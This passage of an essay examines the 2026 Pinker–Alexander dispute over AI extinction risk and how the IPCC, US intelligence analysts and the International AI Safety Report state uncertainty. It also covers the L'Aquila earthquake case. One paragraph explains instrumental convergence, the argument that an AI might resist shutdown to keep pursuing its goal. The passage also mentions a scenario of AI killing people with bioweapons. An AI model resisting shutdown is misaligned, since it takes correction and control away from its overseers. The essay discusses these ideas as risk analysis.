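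Alexander doesn't need an exact definition of intelligence to predict that models will improve, and his argument on this point is stronger than Pinker's. But rising test scores don't show how much a very clever system could do without slow experiments, or what goals it would have, and those are the parts of Pinker's case that bear on extinction.

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Quillette, which published both his pieces, lists its reading time as 52 minutes, compared with 8 for the first letter. Alexander had written that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used that question as the title of his first part and directed it at AI 2027, quoting the ending in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

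Pinker was careless with the date. He says that Alexander has given no date for extinction, then adds that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the authors' most likely year. But 2027 was their most likely year for AI to overtake human experts, and the passage Pinker had just quoted sets the killing in mid-2030. He does mention that the authors' medians were later, but a reader could easily think that Alexander had predicted the end of the world for the following year.

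Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than the tone of their dispute suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) points out that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban.

### What Pinker had said about language models

Alexander accuses Pinker of having thought, at each generation of language models, that AI was unlikely to get much smarter. He traces this back to 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

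The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. In a 2022 discussion, Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the discussion, wrote at the time in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker, Marcus and two others were on the whole "more impressed by GPT-3's blunders", while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. This supports Alexander's account of which side Pinker was on. That side turned out to be wrong, since GPT-4 could do the sum.

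Pinker also made a different argument that year, which Hanania reproduces in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. He defends IQ as a measure of differences between people but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers also tend to be better fencers and shooters, he argues, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and extrapolating from it to a "superathlete" is fantasy. Alexander counts this argument as part of the same run of failed predictions, but it is a view about what intelligence is. A person can hold it while expecting the next model to be much better, so those failures don't refute it.

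In 2023, Pinker noted that AI at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander says Pinker was tripling down on his claim. Pinker's statement is weaker than that, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady improvement. Still, his doubt has held up poorly, since METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle grew about twelvefold between the spring of 2025 and May 2026.

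We cannot tell how badly Pinker did, because "doubt" doesn't specify a probability. If exponential improvement happened, his squared error would be 0.30 had he given it a 45% chance, and 0.90 had he given it 5%. Alexander assumes something like 5%, and Pinker's admirers may assume 45%.

Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee that companies would release AI products so recklessly, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarised The Decoder's report on his September letter. He made both concessions before Alexander's reply appeared.

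The point about recklessness weakens Pinker's position more. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and thinks the remedy is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. That remedy is reassuring only if companies carry it out. If they have been more reckless than he expected, he has to explain why they will be careful in future, or who will make them.

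"Dishonorable" is still the wrong word for this record. Pinker's forecasts were vague and mostly too low, and he has acknowledged the general point. Alexander once took a much more relaxed view of such errors. In a 2019 essay quoted in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*, he mocked people who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over his remarks on AI. He called Pinker "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and told readers to keep the good ones and discard the rest. Perhaps Alexander would say that this was advice for people choosing what to read, and that a famous man who sways the public on a matter of survival must meet a higher standard. That distinction is reasonable, and it makes Pinker's carelessness more serious, but it doesn't make him dishonest.

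The complaint about tone has more substance. Pinker rightly told Alexander that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person, but he hasn't always kept the two apart. In a statement that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023), Pinker wrote that the people who discuss existential threats from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He said these had "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. This is a criticism of how a group of people think, and Alexander, one of the group's best-known writers, could fairly feel that it was about him although Pinker hadn't named him.

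### "Moods with decimal points"

In 2023, Pinker criticised discussions of AI risk for habitually starting from a couple of assumptions and building a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one dubious assumption after another. He thought these discussions had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and real AI. Cowen called this criticism harsh but close to his own view.

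Any one story of AI catastrophe that depends on a long chain of events is improbable, but there are many possible stories. Pinker's optimism also depends on a chain of conditions. Companies have to know how to make their systems safe, spend the money, and keep doing so while their competitors hurry.

Pinker also rejects the figures that people in the debate attach to extinction. Robbins quotes him calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points." Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint when they argue against using such numbers in policy, and much of their argument holds up for extinction. Pinker is less consistent when he uses the numbers himself. He writes that Alexander thinks extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market for Rubio's chances. The comparison is meant to make Alexander look silly, but it works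 only if Alexander's figure means something.

Pinker gives Alexander's estimate as "between one in five and one in three", a range he made by combining figures from two essays. Alexander's estimate was about one in three in 2023 and 20% by June 2026, when he was also calling for better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins gives 25 to 30%, which matches neither essay.

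A fall from one in three to one in five halves the odds, from 1:2 to 1:4. To justify it, Alexander would need to have seen evidence twice as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where AI kills everyone. If his estimate is more than a mood, he should be able to say what that evidence was, especially since AI improved so quickly over the same three years. Pinker's phrase is unfair to him if he can, and a fairly good description if he can't.

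### What an outsider has to know

Scholars from other disciplines have good reasons to join this debate. Whether intelligent beings tend to seek dominance is partly a question about evolution, which AI researchers don't study. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) adds that Pinker has spent much of his career studying regular and irregular verbs and the mental computations that produce them, so he comes to language models with knowledge of mechanisms. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the assumption people made after Coxon's resignation that the builders of AI must know best. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks journalists believe industry insiders too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box". If only people who build AI could speak about its dangers, the public would hear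 mostly from people whose income depends on AI.

Most readers can't check a famous scholar's argument any better than they can check Hinton's. Singal writes that some smart people take the danger seriously, others call it hysterical nonsense, and the debate is exceptionally hard for an average person to follow. Many readers will rely on the scholar's reputation instead. When Pinker tells them that the worriers confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, they will assume that the worriers have no answer.

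One of the oldest arguments for AI risk, instrumental convergence, explains why an AI might resist being switched off even if it had no urge to dominate. An AI with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it with more resources, and less likely if somebody switched it off. It could therefore resist for the same reason that a person who only wants to finish a book might lock the door. The argument may fail, since real AI systems might have modest goals or accept correction. But a critic who leaves it out has rebutted only a weaker version of the case for AI risk.

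Pinker's remarks to Hanania in 2023 suggest that he hadn't read much of the literature he was dismissing. He thought that believers in superintelligence treat IQ as "a magic potion", and couldn't recall any of them mentioning psychometrics or behavioural genetics, though he said he might be wrong. He was wrong, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, estimates how much parents could raise their children's IQ by selecting embryos.

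Pinker knows how to consult specialists. While writing *Enlightenment Now*, he met Aaronson and questioned him about entropy, randomness and information. In *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson reports that the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his own name. It is fair to ask Pinker to describe the strongest argument for worry in terms its proponents would accept, and then say what is wrong with it. He need not learn how to train a language model to do this. How much he has to read depends on how much he claims, so calling the argument "preposterous" requires much more reading than saying "I'm not convinced".

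Alexander has the same duty, since he is just as much an outsider. He cited specialists who agree with him in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), but he has also been accused of getting an opponent's views wrong. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's account of his views on AI "a gross misrepresentation". Cowen said Alexander had left out that AI was going to happen anyway, that China would build it too, and that nobody can do much more for safety before seeing more of the technology. In the same paragraph, Cowen said he was a fan of Alexander's, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan.

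### Whether rejecting 20% requires another number

If someone who has never seen a bridge's plans tells you it has a 20% chance of collapsing, you can reject his figure for lack of evidence without offering your own. Similarly, a critic who says that nobody has any basis for estimating the chance of extinction doesn't have to estimate it himself, and it would be odd if he did.

Pinker calls most AI risk scenarios preposterous, and people don't use that word for something they think might be 15% likely. He must have an upper limit in mind, even if he has never put a number on it. He would help his readers by saying whether it is nearer to 1% or to one in a million. Even "under 1%" would be specific enough for others to dispute, without claiming more precision than he has.

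A sceptic has an obvious reason to refuse to name a figure. People will quote it without his doubts, as they did with Hinton's, and he will have joined a practice that he considers worthless. He may also fear that 1% of eight billion lives will sound like an argument for drastic measures. These are real drawbacks, but they don't excuse him from giving his readers some way to find out if he is wrong, which a bare verdict of "preposterous" doesn't do.

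A nearer-term prediction would be easier to check than a p(doom). Pinker asked in his letter whether bets shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions", and his and Alexander's views of intelligence suggest one. If Pinker is right that every mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others, the best AI models of 2030 should still fail at some mental tasks that most adults find easy. Alexander grants that today's models are uneven, but thinks that if they keep improving, even their weakest abilities will eventually surpass people's. The two could agree on a list of tasks now and test the best models on them in 2030. The result wouldn't settle whether AI will kill anyone, but Pinker would then have a forecast on record that others could score.

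### Refusing to debate

Alexander's best reason for wanting a live debate is that a writer can choose which objections to answer. Pinker can ignore an embarrassing sentence from 2022 in an essay, but if someone read it aloud in front of an audience, he would have to explain it or visibly avoid it. He tells a very large audience not to believe certain people, and it seems fair that he should sometimes face them. Shapira devotes a segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to whether Pinker "owes us a debate".

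Pinker's objections to the format are stronger. He says he has taken part in only one such debate, with Matt Ridley as his partner. Their opponent Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won the vote, but the audience presumably learned nothing about the state of the world from the result. Alexander agrees that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but says he wanted one anyway to watch Pinker "squirm". Alexander also said he had never debated in public, and an inexperienced debater might do worse than he deserves against a practised speaker.

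Because this debate took place in writing, readers can compare Alexander's account of 2022 with what Aaronson wrote at the time, and can notice that Pinker's figure of six weeks doesn't fit a passage he quotes on the same page. Hardly anyone would have done either while listening to a live debate.

Other sceptics have refused less graciously. That autumn, Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, turned down an invitation from the podcaster Liron Shapira. In *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F\*\*king Stupid”*, Shapira says that Hutchins posted a line in quotation marks that Shapira never wrote, then said he would "sooner watch paint dry" than come on the show, and blocked him. We have only Shapira's account, but if it is accurate, Hutchins had a duty to correct the false quotation, though still no duty to give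 an interview.

A public figure who calls other people's fears preposterous owes them an answer, and Pinker gave two, the second almost an hour long. He had no duty to give it on a stage, but one live format avoids most of what he dislikes. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he discussed AGI and p(doom) with Deutsch, a physicist also known as a defender of progress, with no vote at the end. A similar conversation with Alexander would let each man ask about what the other had left out.

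## Written rules for stating uncertainty in climate science, intelligence and AI

Pinker's "preposterous" and Coxon's "could" don't correspond to any agreed probability. Two professions that advise governments have tried to fix this with a likelihood scale, a table that matches words to ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. American intelligence analysts use the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203.

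| IPCC | Range | American intelligence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% | almost certain | 95–99% |
| very likely | 90–100% | very likely | 80–95% |
| likely | 66–100% | likely | 55–80% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | almost no chance | 1–5% |

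The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An American analyst may call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome described as "likely" may be nearly certain.

Neither the climate scale nor the American intelligence scale was designed for the risk of extinction. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey would count as "very unlikely" on both, a term that can sound reassuring even though a 10% chance of extinction is a serious risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too low for any term on the American scale.

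### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

Stephen Schneider and Richard Moss wrote the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty in 2000. Schneider wanted scientists to say what their probabilities are based on. In the current version, the IPCC asks authors to make two separate judgements.

The first judgement is confidence. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They then use both grades to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The second judgement is likelihood, which authors give only if they can put numbers on the uncertainty, using statistics, models or expert elicitation (a structured way of collecting specialists' probabilities).

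The same likelihood can come with different levels of confidence. You can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have hardly any confidence in your guess that there is a 50% chance of life under the ice of one of Jupiter's moons. Unless otherwise stated, an IPCC likelihood comes with at least high confidence.

The IPCC's 2013 report had to judge whether humans caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. Its authors went through roughly these steps:

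1. They assessed the evidence, which included temperature records, the physics of greenhouse gases, and models run with and without human influence. It came from many independent groups, who largely agreed, so confidence was high.
2. They estimated the sizes. The world had warmed by 0.6 to 0.7°C, and the human contribution was likely between 0.6 and 0.8°C. It could exceed the total because natural influences might have cooled the planet slightly.
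3. They chose "extremely likely", an additional term for 95 to 100%.

The third step involves more judgement than it seems to. If the uncertainty followed an ordinary bell curve, the range in the second step would imply well under a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans had caused less than half of the warming. The authors claimed much less certainty because the models might share errors that the statistics don't capture. The grades rest on the author teams' own evaluation of the science, according to the 2013 report's explanation of the scales, which GreenFacts reproduces.

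Fixed terms also let readers follow a judgement over time. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that humans had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it stated as a fact that humans had warmed the planet. The comparison isn't exact, because the early statements were about greenhouse gases alone. Readers can't follow Hinton's 10% in this way, because the event and the period it refers to keep changing.

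The IPCC itself took a while to use the scales consistently. According to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, authors who covered the physics of the climate in the 2007 report mostly used likelihood, while those who covered its effects on people and nature used both likelihood and confidence.

### What readers make of the words

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave members of the American public sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, and showing them the IPCC's official table of definitions didn't eliminate the gap. Their answers also depended on what they already believed about climate change.

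Readers came closer to the intended meaning, whatever their politics, when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

These experiments support Hubinger's decision to give a figure over Gold's advice to leave it out, since readers tend to interpret words to suit their existing views. But they tested whether readers understood what the authors meant, not whether the authors were right.

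### The glacier error

In 2007 the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. This was badly wrong, because many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so quickly. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with one glaciologist.

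The sentence used the language of the likelihood scale without the assessment of evidence that is supposed to come first. When the Japanese government reviewed the draft, it asked which level of likelihood "very high" stood for, but the authors left the phrase unchanged. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the authors hadn't applied its standards of evidence properly.

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, then reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It found that the process had worked well overall, but that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence. Other statements were too vague to be proved wrong, which makes high confidence in them worthless, and the claim "AI could kill us all" is vague in the same way.

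The IPCC responded with new guidance on which literature authors may use and what review editors must do, a protocol for correcting errors in earlier reports, and a task group on conflicts of interest. These changes would not have guaranteed that someone caught the glacier sentence, but they gave critics a place to send corrections. There is no such place for correcting a p(doom) estimate from an old interview.

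### Too little drama

The glacier error was an exaggeration, but a 2013 study by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues found that climate scientists more often err by understatement. Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and feel that a false alarm damages their reputation more than an understatement does.

Leaving a process out of a projection because nobody can quantify it has the same effect on the total as assuming it is zero. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out possible future increases in the speed at which ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists couldn't model them well. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers saw only the range. Satellites have since shown the sea rising faster than the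 IPCC's central projections.

Not every projection fits the pattern. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, but the planet warmed more slowly, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than assumed. A handful of cases also can't establish how often a whole field understates its findings. The study is still a reason not to assume that the more cautious-sounding of two experts is the more accurate one. Mastrandrea and colleagues try to counter understatement by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes as well as the central estimate when the consequences would be severe.

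### The rules for American intelligence

The American rules were also a response to an intelligence estimate of October 2002, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The National Intelligence University counts it among the estimates that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed a law that requires agencies to check, among other things, whether their analysts express uncertainty properly. The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

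US Intelligence Community Directive 203 has a likelihood scale, like the IPCC's, but analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The IPCC allows both. Its 2013 report said that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, and added "medium confidence" in brackets. A reader could easily think the second phrase weakens the first.

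Other rules in the directive would improve most public statements about AI risk. Analysts have to:

- separate what their sources report from what they assume or conclude themselves
- describe possible bias and motives in their sources
- name signs that would change their judgement
- explain how a new judgement differs from the previous one
- consider alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have a large impact.

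Under ODNI's rules, analysts also aren't supposed to avoid a difficult judgement because they might be wrong. A scientist who refuses to give any estimate can defend that as modesty, but an analyst would at least have to explain why the uncertainty is so large.

It is less clear how well the rules work. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief calls the scale restrictive and says analysts rarely use it, putting the chance that they do at "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)". That range matches none of the seven terms. Each agency must review its own products against the standards, but *Better together*, a study by Marcoci and colleagues, found that individual raters applied them unreliably. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a dependable verdict required at least three raters.

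In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that respected insiders developed the profession's standards without testing them, and that some current practices may make analysis worse. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to copy the directive wholesale into AI research.

### Scoring 1,514 intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts mostly forecast events that will happen once or not at all, such as a particular war or election. A likelihood scale can help only if experts can be calibrated about such events. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) tested whether they can, using forecasts that Canadian analysts had made in their ordinary work.

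The forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. One typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts attached numbers only to internal drafts, so the politicians who read the finished reports never saw them.

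Two outside specialists determined what had happened. The mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The analysts leaned the right way on 94% of the forecasts. Mandel and Barnes also split the score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall. The second is how much the analysts improved on that score by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The third is the penalty for imperfect calibration. The analysts therefore removed about three quarters of the uncertainty (0.182 ÷ 0.240), compared with about a fifth for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock.

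The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a professional habit of caution, since analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

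The sample leaves out the vaguest forecasts. About 16% of the original forecasts had no number because the analysts used words like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the rest had unclear outcomes. Leaving out either group might have hidden bad forecasts. But when Mandel and Barnes counted every "could" and "might" as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097, and a similar test for the unclear outcomes gave 0.090. The later study *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* scored 2,013 forecasts made in words, and again found good calibration and underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

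Experts can thus be well calibrated about one-off events, at least over short periods. The forecasts in the first study looked ahead about a year at most, and those under six months didn't differ noticeably in accuracy from the longer ones. We can infer very little from this about a forecast for the next ten years, let alone for 2100. The analysts also knew their regions and had many earlier wars and elections to learn from.

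The lowest probability the analysts could give, apart from zero, was 10%. So even a perfect score on this scale couldn't have shown whether they could tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk, a difference that matters for extinction.

Mandel and Barnes's remedy for underconfidence has the same problem. They made the forecasts more extreme after the fact, for example by turning 75% into 90%, which cut the average calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5. But the adjustment also turned every 10% into zero. That improved the average across ordinary political questions, but a government that treated a 10% chance of extinction as zero wouldn't take any precautions. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before using the adjustment.

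### The International AI Safety Report

AI has an assessment similar to the IPCC's. Governments requested it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, came out in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft.

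The contributors include people who disagree sharply elsewhere. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Eli Lifland and Dan Hendrycks were informal reviewers. This makes it hard to dismiss the result as the work of one camp. However, a disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone involved, including Bengio.

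Bengio and colleagues summarise the evidence but make no specific policy recommendations. They want to help governments with what they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

The International AI Safety Report is less precise about uncertainty than the IPCC. Its summary uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without tying them to percentages. According to the summary, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Those three possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and the summary doesn't identify the most likely one. This edition also uses forecasts and scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which should make other parts more specific.

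The executive summary doesn't give a probability of extinction. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the writers found widely differing expert views on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Earlier editions had dealt with the subject in much the same way:

- The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". Its writers said that expert opinion can offer some guidance where research is scarce, but "cannot replace research".
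- The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed the extinction of humanity among the hypothesised outcomes of losing control. It added that researchers had described the routes to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and that computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's control without bringing down the internet.

Leaving out a probability is defensible, because an average of estimates between 0% and 99% would suggest an agreement that doesn't exist, and journalists would quote it as the world's official p(doom). But the writers could still use the IPCC's other scale, which needs no probabilities. They might write "limited evidence, low agreement" both for extinction from loss of control and for the claim that companies will keep control. Readers would then see that the evidence for the reassuring claim is also weak. The writers would have to explain that low confidence doesn't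 mean low probability, since many people would confuse the two.

The two bodies also give governments different roles. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a government can't easily disown the findings later. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the British government commissioned the AI report. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, but the writers have full control of the content, and the governments' nominees provide only technical feedback. This protects the writers from political bargaining over each sentence, but it also means that no government has committed itself to their conclusions.

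The IPCC also draws mainly on peer-reviewed research, and the glacier error shows what can happen when it doesn't check other sources. In AI, much of the important evidence comes from the companies that sell the technology. For example, Bengio and colleagues rely on companies' pre-release tests when they report that the tests couldn't rule out a model helping a novice to develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 marks work published by AI companies with an asterisk in its reference list, so readers can at least see who produced the evidence.

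Peer review would also be too slow for some of it. The 2026 edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR's 80% time horizon for the Mythos preview was about three hours.

### A code for AI safety research

Neither the IPCC's guidance nor ICD 203 applies to an AI researcher who publishes a paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code for such researchers. It has eight principles:

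| Principle | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | register their hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, or record why they can't |
| Integrity | report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportional claims | claim no more than the measurements support |
| Independent verification | have an outside team try to break any major safety claim |
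| Stewardship | keep data and models in permanent, documented versions |
| Organised scepticism | make adversarial review routine and publish the criticism |
| Uncertainty accounting | keep a list of assumptions, unknowns and results that would refute the claim |
| Epistemic hygiene | label speculation and invite critics from other fields |

The guide for scoring papers replaces the last principle with "decision relevance", a useful but different requirement that researchers say what their results do and don't imply for the people who will use them.

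The requirements depend on how people will use a claim. For early ideas, researchers need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If their claims serve to justify releasing a model or making a policy, they would have to follow all eight principles, unless publishing the details would help someone do harm. In that case, a named committee would decide what to withhold and record its reasons.

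Navaie tried the scoring guide on eight well-known papers, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points per principle. All eight scored zero on uncertainty accounting. He says that independent verification also scored near zero in every group of papers, but in his table it scored between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. Integrity scored zero in all four. His third principle is meant to prevent this kind of overstatement. He acknowledges that the sample was hand-picked and that a second rater scored only three of the papers.

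In a separate pilot, one person rated ten papers. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. That is too little evidence to describe a whole field. But if the pattern holds, AI safety researchers already admit uncertainty readily enough, but their results lack independent tests.

A company that adopted the code alone would do extra work while its competitors didn't. Navaie therefore looks to institutions that could impose it on everyone:

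- Conferences and journals could refuse papers that make safety claims without outside checks.
- Funders could set aside 5 to 10% of their budgets for safety research to pay teams that try to refute prominent claims.
- Regulators could write the requirements into the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and public bodies could ask for them when they buy AI systems.

To make cheating harder, he suggests random checks and a lottery that decides which claims an independent team will test.

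All of this concerns research papers, but most of the statements that alarmed or reassured the public in September 2026 were posts and interviews, which a conference can't reject. Under the code's lightest requirements, Hubinger would have had to list his main uncertainties and label his 10% as a conjecture. But when Darren Jones cited him in calling for a treaty, the estimate became part of a case for policy, and Hubinger had no control over that.

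Employers have power over what researchers say in public, but they would be a poor choice to enforce such a code. An AI company could use the code to demand pages of documentation from an employee who warns about its products and none from a chief executive who says they are safe.

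## How other fields handle warnings and reassurances about disaster

In October 2012 an Italian judge convicted seven members of an expert committee of manslaughter over an earthquake and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The charge was that they had wrongly reassured people, not that they had failed to predict the earthquake. Higher courts later cleared the six scientists among them.

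### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for a couple of months when a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's Major Risks Committee for the next day. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* says the experts reportedly concluded that a swarm of small tremors doesn't make a large one more likely, and that nobody needed to do anything. Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had spoken in an interview of a discharge of energy, the idea being that the tremors made the city safer.

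Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some residents had been going outdoors for safety whenever the ground shook. According to *L'Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal*, the judge at the first trial, Marco Billi, concluded that 29 of the victims had stayed inside that night because of the committee's reassurances.

The prosecution accused the seven of giving "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information. Billi explained that they were guilty of failing to "discharge their duties under the law", not of failing to predict the earthquake (ScienceAlert). He also accused them of taking part uncritically in a "media operation". There was some evidence of one, since a wiretap implicated Bertolaso in planting the idea about energy and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public (Rosen 2014).

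In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They said only his words could be linked to what some of the victims did, according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, and held him responsible for 13 of the 29 deaths. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious". A year later Italy's supreme court confirmed the acquittals and the remaining conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

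One of the scientists, Giulio Selvaggi, told the appeal court that they had shown the meeting a map that put L'Aquila at the highest hazard level (Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*). Their lawyers said that talking to the public was the job of De Bernardinis and two other officials. This defence was enough to acquit them, but it didn't help the residents, who had heard the interview and not the discussion of the map. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals were right, but told Physics World that seismologists "need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated".

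Even an accurate statement might have misled people. The writer David Wolman, quoted in AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014), says that a scientist who hears "improbable" remembers that rare events do occur, while other people take it to mean that the event won't happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tremors had raised the chance of a deadly earthquake that week from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. A seismologist could truthfully call such an earthquake improbable. But the risk would have been 20 times higher than before, and a resident who knew both figures might well have accepted the small inconvenience of sleeping in the car.

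Researchers at an AI company can end up in the position of the L'Aquila scientists when an executive cites their tests as proof that a product is safe. They know what the tests didn't cover, and if he claims more than the tests support, they should correct him where his listeners will hear it. The only L'Aquila conviction that stood was that of the man who had reassured people in public, so reassurance is not always the cautious choice for an expert, though people sometimes treat it that way. The scientists still spent years in court before they were cleared, which is a good reason not to leave such questions to criminal judges.

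A court could also ask what each victim had heard and done, because residents could protect themselves by going outdoors. Individuals would have no similar way to protect themselves from a superintelligence. A false reassurance about AI would cause harm slowly, through the decisions of governments and companies, and tracing a death back to one interview would be much harder.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

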